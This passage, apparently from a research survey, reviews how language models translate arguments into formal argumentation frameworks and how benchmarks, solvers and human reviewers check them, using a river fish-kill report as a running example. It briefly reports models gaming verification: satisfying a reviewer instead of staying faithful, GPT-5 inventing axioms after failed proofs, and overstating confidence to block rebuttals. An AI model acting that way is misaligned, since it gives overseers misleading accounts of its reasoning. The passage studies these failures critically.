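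The models also made the naming mistake from the river example. The expert used one symbol for a complaint that the company can resolve within 15 days, but most models used several variants. One rule let a company close a complaint if the company had complied with certain other clauses, but the models' rules for those clauses never used the matching symbols, so the condition could never be met. When given a list of earlier symbols, the models reused them more often, but also used them where they did not belong.

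### Checking a graph with a second model

Many systems have a second language model review the graph that the first one wrote. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared such a reviewer with a simple program. They damaged copies of human-drawn argument graphs for 112 short texts by deleting a field, duplicating an identifier, pointing an arrow at a nonexistent node, or adding circular support. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught 96% to 100% of each kind of damage in at least one of three attempts.

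But it also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of those 112 changed between identical requests. It objected more often to graphs with exceptions (13.8%) than to the others (5.6%). In some objections it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, though a defeasible audit depends on telling the two apart. The program found all the damage, raised no false alarms, and took about a millisecond per graph.

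Neither instrument would have helped with the river paragraph, because all five mistakes produce graphs without structural errors. Bąba and Chudziak also propose, but have not tested, running a solver and flagging any graph whose main claim comes out undecided or defeated. On the river paragraph, this would flag the careful translation and pass the three mistaken ones that lead to acceptance. They intend the flag to inform a later review, not to reject the graph. Still, if a system sent flagged graphs back to the model for revision, it would reward the model for finding some way to make the claim succeed. GPT-5 similarly invented axioms after proofs failed.

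An earlier system by the same two researchers, *CAF-Gen* (2026), does send graphs back for revision, and its acceptance rate rose from 34.6% to 91.3%. Some of that increase comes from correcting real errors. But when the reviewer's objections are unreliable, the first model also learns to satisfy the reviewer, so the acceptance rate does not measure faithfulness.

### Translating back and comparing translations

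Another remedy is to translate the formal version back into prose. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model formalize a rule, translate the result back into English, and formalize that English again. A solver then checked whether the two formal versions were logically equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They used a separate language model to measure how much the meaning changed between each original rule and its back-translation. The change was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed.

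Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. If the first translation drops "a resident says", the back-translation will state as fact that there were dead fish the day before, the second formalization will match the first, and the check will pass. So someone still has to compare the back-translation with the original paragraph.

Amrollahi and colleagues worked in first-order logic, where equivalence has a standard definition. Two versions of a set of defeasible rules need more than the same current verdict to be equivalent, because their verdicts may differ when the evidence changes. For example, a translation that treats an overdue calibration as a rebuttal and one that treats it as an undercutter may agree on the full evidence but disagree on part of it. The river paragraph contains four pieces of evidence, so a program can compare two translations on all 16 combinations. This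 would still not test objections for which neither translation has a symbol.

The same comparison works for two independent translations of the original, which will often differ. In Kim and colleagues' two-stage runs, a model gave the same answer all three times on only 61% to 72% of the problems, partly because it translated the same sentence differently each time. For example, "someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everybody in another. An auditor can use such differences to find sentences to reread. Agreement between translations is less informative, especially when the same model produced both, because it may misread a sentence the same way twice.

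### Templates

A template makes the translator look for things that the text leaves out. Toulmin's scheme has six slots: grounds, a claim, a warrant linking them, backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably", and a rebuttal that names exceptional circumstances. Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, define the scheme formally, translate it into ASPIC+, and suggest it as a standard for arguments that language models write. In ASPIC+, the warrant becomes a rule, and the rebuttal becomes a condition that would undercut the rule. An attack exists only if another argument concludes that the condition holds. This correctly handles "she may have the date wrong", which goes into the rebuttal slot of the resident's argument and has no effect until somebody produces evidence for it.

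Other parts of the scheme suit an audit less well. Bex and Prakken make a warrant strict if its qualifier is "necessarily" or "certainly", so an AI would protect its argument from rebuttal by overstating its confidence. An auditor should choose the type of rule from the evidence, not the adverb. In their logic, arguments can attack one another only through the rebuttal slot, and there are no preferences. The arguments for k and ¬k would therefore both stand unless someone listed each as an exception to the other. No argument can attack the grounds, so an auditor could not challenge an invented sensor reading. Bex and Prakken make these choices to stay close to Toulmin, and full ASPIC+ includes the missing attacks.

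*Argumentation schemes* are more specific templates. In 2008, Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued 60 common patterns of everyday argument, which come with critical questions. For an argument from witness testimony, the questions include whether the witness was in a position to know and whether she is honest. If the answer to one of these questions is "no" and evidence supports that answer, the translator has an undercutter.

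Models can fill some of these slots. *ArgBench* (2026) analyzes the errors of three open models and finds them good at identifying warrants but much weaker at judging the quality of an argument. A template also needs a fixed list of permitted entries. When Bąba and Chudziak had a model fill in graphs, it never broke the rules for fields with such a list. The field for the argumentation scheme had none, and in 27 of 385 arguments the model entered something that was not a scheme, such as "undercutter argument". A fixed list would have prevented this, but a program still could not tell whether the model had chosen the right scheme.

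### Human review

People also disagree about translations. Two annotators working for Wang and colleagues gave the same label to 81% of the contract examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause was enough to imply a statement. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment by Witt and colleagues in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of Australian copyright law into defeasible deontic logic. The coders agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules when they worked independently, and 26% to 53% after they settled on a common vocabulary. An auditor therefore cannot expect one correct formalization, and should check which defensible formalizations lead to different verdicts.

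Reviewers need to see the rules in a form they can read. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a user writes a rule in plain English and a language model proposes a formal version. A program rejects malformed proposals, and a second model may add warnings. The user then sees the proposal in symbols and as a sentence, and decides whether to apply it. The sentence uses "necessarily" for a strict rule and "normally" for a defeasible one. Fixed templates produce it from the formal rule and a glossary, so no model can hide a mistake at this stage, although a misleading glossary entry still could. For the strict version of d₅, the user would read that high ammonia from the discharge "necessarily" means that the discharge killed the fish, which a biologist would probably question.

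The tool uses ASPIC−, a relative of ASPIC+ that also lets arguments rebut the conclusions of strict steps, so this mistake alone would not determine the outcome there. Users can switch off an assumption or a defeasible rule and see which conclusions would change before committing to the change. The paper describes a demonstration and gives no figures on how often users catch a wrong translation.

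Reviewers have limited time, so it helps to direct them to the assumptions that affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest sets of assumptions that would change a verdict and asking a lawyer to check only those, though they have not tried it. For the river paragraph, a program could find that k is accepted if the resident has the date wrong and rejected if the ammonia did not come from the discharge. The auditor would then ask the resident how she remembers the date, and ask a biologist whether anything upstream of the outfall releases ammonia.

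## How well do language models revise conclusions when evidence changes?

A solver can recompute every verdict in the river case when new evidence arrives, but only after someone has translated the case into rules and attacks, and mistakes in the translation can change the verdict. If a language model could revise its conclusions correctly by itself, an auditor could skip the translation and give it the evidence directly. Researchers have tested whether models can do this, using problems generated from formal theories so that a program can calculate the right answers.

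### Witnesses who call each other liars

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) turns argument graphs into puzzles about testimony. The rule is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. In one of the shortest puzzles, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, so we should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, we should believe Alice again.

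On 2,500 such chains with up to 25 witnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 77% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Most of the models believed Alice too often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, argued that there was no further evidence for Bob's accusation, although the rule is to believe Bob without any.

Branching puzzles exposed another mistake. Suppose Bob and Charlie both call Alice a liar, and Dan calls Charlie a liar. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but nobody disputes Bob's, so we should not believe Alice. GPT-4o worked through the statements in order, but it no longer accounted for Bob's when it reached Dan's, and it concluded that Alice was telling the truth. When the researchers reversed the order of the statements, it answered correctly.

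These models date from 2024, and their scores are out of date. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, already solved all 75 chains it was given. It also solved 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. In all 22 errors, it accepted what Alice said when it should not have.

### Evidence for and against what a model already believes

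*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models treat welcome and unwelcome evidence alike. Its 900 generated conversations are about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that no model can answer from memory. Each conversation starts with general rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers whether the hypothesis holds ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). In conversations about default rules, it also classifies the fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect.

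The main comparison covers turns where the model had just answered "yes". The table gives some of the results for default rules. The last column covers cases where the right answer at the end differed from the one at the start.

| Model | Correct after supporting evidence | Correct after contrary evidence | Wrongly ended with its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 43.3% |
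| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 4.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns confirmation bias. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the contrary facts as weakening the hypothesis, so they conclude that it identified the contrary evidence but did not revise its conclusion.

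The last column suggests that the low scores in the second column are only partly evidence that models fail to revise their conclusions. GPT-5-mini ended with its first answer only 2% of the time, so it probably often changed from "yes" to "unknown". Sadhu and colleagues say their scoring program returns "no" when an exception blocks a chain of defaults, and "unknown" when two equally specific arguments conflict. But in Reiter's logic, an exception only removes the reason for a conclusion. A model that answered "unknown" for this reason would lose the point even though it was right not to treat an undercutter as a rebuttal. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without thinking ended with their first answer in nearly half of these cases, so they did sometimes fail to revise.

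Qwen3-32B's gap almost closed when the model reasoned before answering. Only two of the ten configurations tested did this, so the study is weak evidence about current models, which usually reason first.

The order of the questions also mattered. Six models were asked about the fact's effect before they were asked about the hypothesis. In this order, Gemma 4 31B recognized contrary evidence as weakening only 26.4% of the time, down from 97.0%. Gemma 4 26B, which had shown no gap between supporting and contrary evidence, now showed a gap of 26 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model whether a new fact weakens a claim should therefore not treat the reply as an independent check on the model's verdict, because either answer can depend on which question came first.

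Most models usually ignored facts that had no bearing on the hypothesis. In conversations about branching hierarchies of categories, all except the two Llama 3.1 models wrongly changed their answer after fewer than 6% of these facts.

### Twelve tasks in ASPIC+

Several older benchmarks no longer distinguish models well. LogicNMR (2022) tests reasoning with default rules through successive updates, and BoardgameQA (2023) tests whether models can use a ranking of sources to resolve contradictions. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, now scores above 92% on both. Deveci and colleagues compared twelve model configurations, which all scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench (2024) but ranged from 1.3% to 39.3% on ArgGYM.

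ArgGYM (September 2026) contains 1,440 problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks. Most give the model a symbolic ASPIC+ theory with meaningless names such as "ko9", and all but one of the tasks use grounded semantics. The model analyses a theory in six of the tasks and changes one in the other six. An argumentation engine either computes the correct analysis in advance or checks the model's analysis. It tests each proposed change by applying it and recalculating the verdicts, and partly correct answers get no credit.

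Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models in 42 configurations. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 82.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 45.0%. No other model reached 40%. The study included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the best score available today may be higher.

The table shows the six analysis tasks. The partial score gives credit for the correct parts of an answer.

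| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully correct | Gemini 3.8 Flash, partial score | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formal theory from a description | 99.2% | 97.5 | 67.5% |
| List every premise and rule that supports a claim | 85.8% | 94.3 | 60.0% |
| Find every point where support for a claim fails | 57.5% | 93.6 | 50.8% |
| Give the status of each listed claim | 61.7% | 97.1 | 34.2% |
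| Decide acceptance under a named semantics | 98.3% | 99.8 | 15.8% |
| Say which claims change status after an update | 86.7% | 98.3 | 46.7% |

The last task most closely resembles what an auditor does when new evidence arrives. In the river case, a model given only the sensor reading, the overdue calibration and the witness, and then given the morning check, would have to report that the check affects the argument based on the witness as well as the one based on the sensor. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded 64.2% of the time. Apart from Gemini and the models in the table, no model exceeded 25%.

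A model can get a high partial score by giving nearly every claim the right status and still be wrong about the claim on which a decision depends. Models made more errors on the status task when a claim had a long derivation or when its correct status was "undecided". The report's conclusion in the full river case has that status. Longer lists of claims did not explain the errors.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most trouble with diagnosis, which means finding where an argument fails. When the theory includes the reading, the overdue calibration and the witness, a complete diagnosis of the claim that the discharge killed the fish must say that the calibration undercuts the inference from the reading and that the witness rebuts the conclusion. An auditor told only about the calibration might recalibrate the sensor and think the problem was solved. Some problems also ask why an objection survives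 a reply. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its overall score from 61.5% to 82.4%, but its diagnosis score was 57.5% at every setting.

Formatting rarely caused these failures. Deveci and colleagues examined the errors from 20 configurations and found that only 6 of 11,671 failed analysis answers were correct but in the wrong layout.

### Comparing the strength of arguments

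ArgGYM also varies how ASPIC+ compares arguments. The last-link ordering compares the final defeasible rules, while the weakest-link ordering takes every uncertain premise and rule into account. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link problems. The gap matters because weakest link is usually the better choice for empirical claims.

The two sets contain different problems, so the orderings may not be the whole cause. To test this, Deveci and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B the same theories under both orderings and asked for the status of each claim. On 60 theories written for weakest link, switching to last link raised its success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. On 60 written for last link, switching to weakest link lowered it from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weakest link is not always harder, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash diagnosed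 73.3% of failed arguments under weakest link and 28.3% under last link.

The models' clearest weakness is in handling preferences between premises. In one task, the model must add preferences that produce a given set of verdicts. Under the weakest-link principle, all 60 of these problems require ranking one premise above another, and 31 of the 42 configurations solved at most 2 of them. In the river case, the equivalent mistake would be failing to see that the outcome depends on whether we trust the log entry more than the witness's statement.

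### Changes that work without being true

The other tasks that require a change involve attacking a claim, defending one, or doing both. On the same theories, Gemini 3.8 Flash found a successful counterargument in 86.7% of cases when it could not add strict rules and 60.0% when it could. Strict rules make shorter solutions possible, and ArgGYM rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest known one, so the length limit was tighter when strict rules were allowed.

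A change can succeed without being reasonable. One published solution defeats a claim by adding two strict rules that start from "gv9", an existing premise with no meaning. The engine accepts the rules because they produce the requested verdicts. In the river case, it would also accept "if it was Tuesday, the discharge did not kill the fish". These scores therefore measure how well a model can find a change with a given effect, and someone else has to judge whether any evidence supports it.

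DeFAb, the benchmark based on the Gene Ontology, shows the same problem with exceptions. In its current evaluation, published in October 2026, Cooper and colleagues gave six models 336 tasks, each in two prompt styles. The model supplies a missing fact in 150 tasks and a missing rule in another 150. In the other 36, it supplies an exception to a prediction that an observation contradicts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task in both styles.

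The other four models failed 1,054 times, mostly for reasons unrelated to logic. In 652 cases the answer broke the required format, and in 366 it reached the length limit. Only 36 answers had an allowed form but not the required effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks in one prompt style and all 336 in the other, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 273 in one and 38 in the other. Reporting only the totals would have made these models look much worse at reasoning than the evidence justifies.

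The perfect scores don't show good judgement about exceptions either. Cooper and colleagues explain why with a theory that predicts that birds fly and covers two penguins and some other birds. Someone observes that one of the penguins does not fly. There are three obvious repairs:

- An exception for that penguin removes the contradicted prediction, but the theory still predicts that the other penguin flies.
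- An exception for all birds also removes predictions that were correct.
- An exception for penguins removes the two wrong predictions and keeps the rest.

DeFAb requires a repair to preserve every other prediction, so the first repair passes and the second fails, as it should. But the third, which a biologist would choose, would also fail because it withdraws the prediction about the second penguin. The test therefore favours the first repair, the only one that explains nothing beyond the observed case.

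The scope of an exception can matter more to an auditor than the exception itself. If the river sensor read too high because sensors of that type drift in cold water, an exception for that sensor alone would resolve the immediate conflict, but the report would still rely on five others with the same fault. Cooper and colleagues are developing stricter tasks in which a language model would see the facts about the other cases but would not be told which of them the exception should cover. They have not yet tested any models on these tasks.

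### Training a model on a verifier's rewards

A program can score the answers, so it can also supply rewards for training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on freshly generated ArgGYM problems. They gave full reward for a completely correct answer and, on four of the analysis tasks, some reward for a partly correct one. The model's success rate on 1,440 unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On levels beyond any in its training, the rate rose from 6.2% to 38.4%, so the model had not simply memorized the kinds of problem it was trained on.

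Most of the gain came from the tasks that require a change, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, compared with a rise from 16.4% to 26.6% on the analysis tasks. Training also did not help with problems that the model almost never solved by chance. The model earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 attempts at adding preferences between premises under the weakest-link principle, and after training it still solved none of those problems.

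The improvement barely carried over to revising beliefs in ordinary language. Belief-R, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a model withdraws an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it. The model scored 49.9 before training and 49.6 afterwards, and almost never withdrew a conclusion either time. Scores on BoardgameQA and LogicNMR, which state their rules and exceptions explicitly, rose by 1.1 and 1.4 points. On LogicBench's yes-or-no questions about nonmonotonic reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.0 points overall and by 6.7 on one type of question about exceptions. This was a single training run on one small model, so a larger model or a different reward might do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model that scores high on formal argumentation will revise its conclusions when a new document undermines them.

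### Dividing the work between a model and a solver

These results don't support letting a model decide alone which conclusions in a long report still stand. Gemini 3.8 Flash made at least one mistake in 38% of its lists of statuses. Once the theory is written formally, a solver computes the same list correctly and almost instantly. A solver can also list every successful attack on an argument, so there is little reason to ask a model for this diagnosis, which it completes only 57.5% of the time.

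The strongest models are more useful for proposing things that a program can check, such as counterarguments, missing rules and preferences that would change a verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol never failed at this on DeFAb's simple theories, and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually succeeded on ArgGYM's more complicated ones. A person still has to judge whether a proposed rule is true and how far an exception should extend.

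The 99.2% result for writing formal theories is no reason to trust a model with the translation, because ArgGYM provides help that the paragraph about the river does not. ArgGYM's descriptions come from sentence templates that mark which rules are strict and which premises are uncertain, and the prompt gives the verdicts that a correct theory must produce.

An auditor can still ask a model for a first opinion on a short argument that has no formal version. Sensible precautions would be to let the model reason at length, to offer "undecided" as an answer, and to repeat the question with the evidence in a different order. If the verdict changes with the order, the argument needs formalizing.

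## Does checking answers with formal argumentation improve them?

Several groups have built systems in which a language model writes arguments and a solver or formula evaluates them. The groups hope to get more correct answers, verdicts that people can contest, and explanations of how the system reached its verdicts. A system can provide one of these benefits without the others, and recent tests cast doubt on whether these systems produce more correct answers.

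### Four stages

Han and colleagues describe four stages that these systems share:

1. Build the arguments and the relations between them.
2. Assess the arguments, for example by rating their strength or ranking their sources.
3. Apply a semantics to find which arguments are acceptable, or how strong each one is.
4. Turn the result into a decision.

In ArgLLM, the system by Freedman and colleagues discussed earlier, a model writes the arguments itself. *ArgRAG*, by Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), takes them from documents instead. It builds on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches for documents about a question and passes them to the model that answers it. LLM-ASPIC+, by Fang and colleagues (2025), and ArgCheck, by Chen and colleagues (2026), both use grounded semantics to guide a model's answer. ARGUS, by Xiao and Li (2026), which is unrelated to the extraction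 tool of the same name mentioned earlier, takes an explanation a model has already given and repairs it when new evidence conflicts with it.

| System | Arguments | Assessment | Semantics | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | written by a model, for and against | the model's ratings | DF-QuAD | true if the strength is above 0.5 |
| ArgRAG | the claim and the retrieved documents | 0.5 for every argument | quadratic energy | true if the strength is at least 0.5 |
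| LLM-ASPIC+ | built from rules | preferences between rules, extracted from the input | grounded | a model answers |
| ArgCheck | collected evidence | priorities between sources | grounded | a model answers |
| ARGUS | the model's explanation | a cost for each possible edit | grounded or preferred | the cheapest repair |

ArgLLM and ArgRAG use a formula to compute the verdict. LLM-ASPIC+ and ArgCheck instead use the semantics to determine which arguments are acceptable, then give that result to a model, which may still ignore it when answering.

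The first stage also limits what a system can represent. ArgRAG has a model label each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and deletes the irrelevant ones. A record that the river sensor was overdue for calibration fits none of these labels, because it undercuts the sensor reading without contradicting the claim that the discharge killed the fish. If the model labels the record irrelevant, the sensor log alone raises the claim's score to 0.6 and ArgRAG returns "true", although nobody has answered the objection. If the model labels it contradicting, ArgRAG treats the overdue calibration as evidence that the discharge didn't kill the fish.

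### Predicting who won a debate

In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared ArgLLM with direct answering and with their own method, Qnt-Arg, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates. The questions included whether a reply changed the original poster's mind, whether the petitioner won in the Supreme Court, and whether Wikipedia's editors decided to delete an article. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments with extended reasoning off. A second kind of model, a *decision model*, returned a probability for each permitted answer.

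| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, answering directly | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decision model, answering directly | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |

Qnt-Arg differs from ArgLLM in three ways. It writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. It rates how valid an argument is separately from how well it bears on its target. It starts the claim at the decision model's probability, whereas the tested version of ArgLLM started every claim at 0.5.

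Starting Qnt-Arg's claims at 0.5 lowered its accuracy to 74.75%, and merging the two ratings instead lowered it to 76.72%. With both changes it scored 72.37%, worse than asking DeepSeek directly. ArgLLM scored almost 8 points lower still, probably because it had fewer arguments and did not base them on what each speaker said.

Much of Qnt-Arg's accuracy therefore comes from the probability it starts with. The decision model alone scored 76.99%, and the arguments added 1.42 points, or 31 more correct answers. Of these, 22 were about Supreme Court cases, where the majority of five DeepSeek answers was more accurate than Qnt-Arg (83.6% against 81.0%). When DeepSeek supplied the starting probability, Qnt-Arg scored 75.30%, only 0.92 points more than DeepSeek's direct answers.

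The arguments helped most on the roughly 900 questions where the decision model gave no answer a probability of at least 0.8. Qnt-Arg produced a net gain of 39 correct answers on these questions. On the rest, it corrected 25 of the model's errors and introduced 33. An auditor with limited time could build a graph only for claims on which the model has low confidence, though this would miss its high-confidence errors.

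Han and colleagues also tested whether the formula matters by giving DeepSeek the same graph, ratings and starting probability and asking it to decide. DeepSeek scored 75.07% and the formula scored 78.41%, which is the best evidence in the study for leaving the third stage to a program. However, DeepSeek also scored below the decision model's own score, so it may have given too little weight to the starting probability.

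These questions test whether a system can predict what people decided, and a sound argument can lose a debate. In one example, the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport won by gaining more of the audience. Qnt-Arg predicted this correctly because it used two arguments that the opponents' emotional anecdotes would not win over undecided listeners. These arguments raised the claim's strength from 0.4918 to 0.5261, just enough to change the answer, but they have no bearing on whether the drugs should be allowed. An auditor of the fish report has a different task, so the results on fact-checking are more relevant.

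### Checking facts against documents

Han and colleagues tested fact-checking on three collections of claims. The table gives each method's percentage correct when given the ten highest-ranked documents. Qlt-Arg, described earlier, is their method for resolving contradictions between documents by credibility. It computes the grounded extension, then gives DeepSeek all the documents, their credibility scores and a list of which documents were accepted.

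| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no documents | 78.56 | 68.00 | 84.00 |
| DeepSeek with documents | 78.23 | 78.00 | 83.00 |
| Decision model with documents | 76.27 | 80.00 | 86.00 |
| ArgRAG | 68.69 | 62.31 | 79.50 |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.33 | 77.89 | 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg only where the semantics rejects a document | 78.40 | 80.50 | 84.00 |

ArgRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval on all three collections, and worse than DeepSeek with no documents. The same was true with five documents instead of ten.

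Qlt-Arg can help when documents disagree. In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's esophagus. DeepSeek answered "yes" with ordinary retrieval. The retrieved passages included a news headline about a burn, but according to the body of the same report, vomiting caused the tear. The decision model rated the body more credible than the headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the body attacked the headline. The grounded extension excluded the headline, and DeepSeek then correctly answered "no".

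But most of the graphs contained no conflicts to resolve. The grounded extension included every document for 73.11% of the claims in CONFACT, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench, so the semantics did not distinguish between the documents in those cases. The same would happen in the river case if a search returned the sensor log and four newspaper articles that repeat its figure. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a risk assessment written by several AI agents, where the graph had many more support relations than attacks.

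Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses Qlt-Arg only if the grounded extension leaves out at least one document, and otherwise uses ordinary retrieval. With the filter, Qlt-Arg beat DeepSeek with ordinary retrieval in all six comparisons (three collections, with five or ten documents), by between 0.17 and 3.08 points. But it beat the best method without argumentation in only two of the six. They introduced the filter after analysing results on the same collections, so its gains may be smaller on new data.

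It is also unclear how much the semantics contributed to those gains. On CONFACT with ten documents and no filter, DeepSeek scored 78.23% when given neither credibility scores nor the list of accepted documents, 78.52% with only the scores, and 80.33% with both. With only the list, it scored 76.72%, which is lower than with neither.

### Why the original papers reported better results

Freedman and colleagues described ArgLLM's accuracy as comparable to that of the usual ways of prompting a model, though even that depends on the version of ArgLLM. They did not report a general gain. They tested four versions and three baselines on 22 combinations of model and dataset, and the best version beat the best baseline in 6 of them.

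The version with one layer of arguments and a claim that starts at 0.5 did worse than direct questioning in 21 of the 22 comparisons. GPT-4o, the largest model tested, answered 85% of medical questions correctly when asked directly. When claims started at 0.5, it scored 74% with one layer of arguments and 76% with two. When claims started at the model's own rating, it scored 83% with one layer and 80% with two. Han and colleagues tested the version that starts at 0.5, so ArgLLM's poor result in their comparison is consistent with the original result.

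Zhu and colleagues reported clear gains for ArgRAG, but over baselines that the documents had made less accurate. On claims about public health, GPT-4.1-mini scored 83.8% with no documents, 63.0% to 67.0% with the ordinary retrieval methods, and 89.8% with ArgRAG and ten documents. The documents came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In their other test, on claims by US presidential candidates, the documents were Reddit discussions that contained misinformation. A method that limits the damage from bad documents had a lot of room to improve on the baselines in these tests. ArgRAG also has the model answer without documents if it finds none of them relevant, so some of its advantage may come from ignoring the documents.

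In the later comparison, ordinary retrieval with ten documents never lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by more than one point, and raised it by ten points on AVeriTeC. This explains why ArgRAG lost its advantage over ordinary retrieval, but not why it fell below DeepSeek without documents. One possible reason is that ArgRAG reduces each document to a label and gives every argument a starting score of 0.5, which discards what the model knows about the claim and the quality of its sources. When Han and colleagues added model ratings and weighted relations, ArgRAG's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 62.31% to 68.84%, still well below ordinary retrieval. The two studies have no model or dataset in common, so nobody can yet separate the effect of newer models from the effect of better documents.

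Training a model to argue may improve its answers. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use a gradual semantics both to train a model to write and rate arguments and to compute its answers. The trained system can also answer "uncertain", which is the right verdict for the fish report when the reading and the witness are equally strong. In that case ArgRAG would return "true" and ArgLLM "false", only because ArgRAG accepts a strength of exactly 0.5 and ArgLLM requires more. On two datasets, the trained system outperformed earlier argumentative methods, but Freedman, Dejl and colleagues describe it only as competitive with direct prediction.

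### Using a solver as an alarm

A solver can also check a model's answer without replacing it. In *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, Galitsky has a model translate medical knowledge and a patient's complaint into a defeasible logic program, runs the program, and compares its conclusion with the model's own diagnosis. If they differ, the system marks the diagnosis as unconfirmed.

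In Galitsky's test with GPT-5, checking answers with formal argumentation raised the F1 score for detecting false medical answers from 0.61 to 0.77, and to 0.80 when argument strength also depended on how the text was organized. But Galitsky created the false answers by adding details that did not fit, such as incompatible symptoms, and made them half of the test. In the original data, fewer than 1% of the answers were false. A system that caught 80% of false answers and wrongly flagged 20% of true ones would have an F1 score of 0.80 on the balanced test. Among 1,000 answers of which 10 were false, it would flag 206, and only 8 of those would be false.

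The translation method is a more serious problem for an audit. Galitsky turns a text's main statements into strict rules or facts and its supporting statements into defeasible rules. In the river paragraph, the main statement is that the discharge killed the fish. If this were entered as a strict fact, no objection could defeat it, and the solver would confirm it regardless of the evidence from the sensor and the witness.

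### Contesting a step

A verdict is *contestable* if a person can dispute a particular part of the reasoning and the verdict then responds as it should. A user can object to an ordinary chatbot's answer in the next message, but nothing guarantees that the model will take the objection into account or reject a bad one.

ArgLLM offers such a guarantee. Besides the earlier result about base strengths, Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and adding one on the other side never raises it. In the river case, an auditor might find a diary in which the witness dates her walk to the day after the discharge. If the auditor adds this as an argument attacking her statement and gives it a base strength of 0.5, the statement's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the strength of the claim that the discharge killed the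 fish rises from 0.572 to 0.722.

The proof covers trees, in which each argument affects the claim through only one path. It also allows a change to have no effect, which can happen under DF-QuAD once a strength reaches 0 or 1. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies a stricter version in which the strength must change.

In ArgRAG, documents that contradict each other attack in both directions, so its graphs are not trees, but users can still change a rating or a relation and recompute. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, ArgRAG accepts a claim because two documents support it, although a third contradicts it. A user who knows the underlying studies lowers the first document's rating to 0.1 and raises the third's to 0.9. The claim's score drops to 0.46, and ArgRAG rejects it.

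Systems that let a model make the final decision lose this guarantee. If an auditor lowers a document's credibility in Qlt-Arg, the grounded extension changes predictably, but DeepSeek's answer may not. Qnt-Arg lets a formula decide instead. On the fact-checking collections with ten documents, the filtered version of Qlt-Arg scored higher than Qnt-Arg on CONFACT and AVeriTeC, and the same on DeepFact-Bench. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a slightly more accurate answer and one that responds reliably to corrections.

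People can also contest a verdict through dialogue. The tool by Bowers and colleagues builds on the *Grounded Discussion Game*, in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent. The proponent has a winning strategy if and only if the argument is in the grounded extension. Before the witness comes forward, a system defending the sensor reading can answer the objection that calibration is overdue by citing the morning check, and the user has no further reply. Once the witness has spoken, the system can answer her only with the reading itself, so it has no winning strategy. A user who plays this game learns, without reading a graph, which objection to the report remains unanswered.

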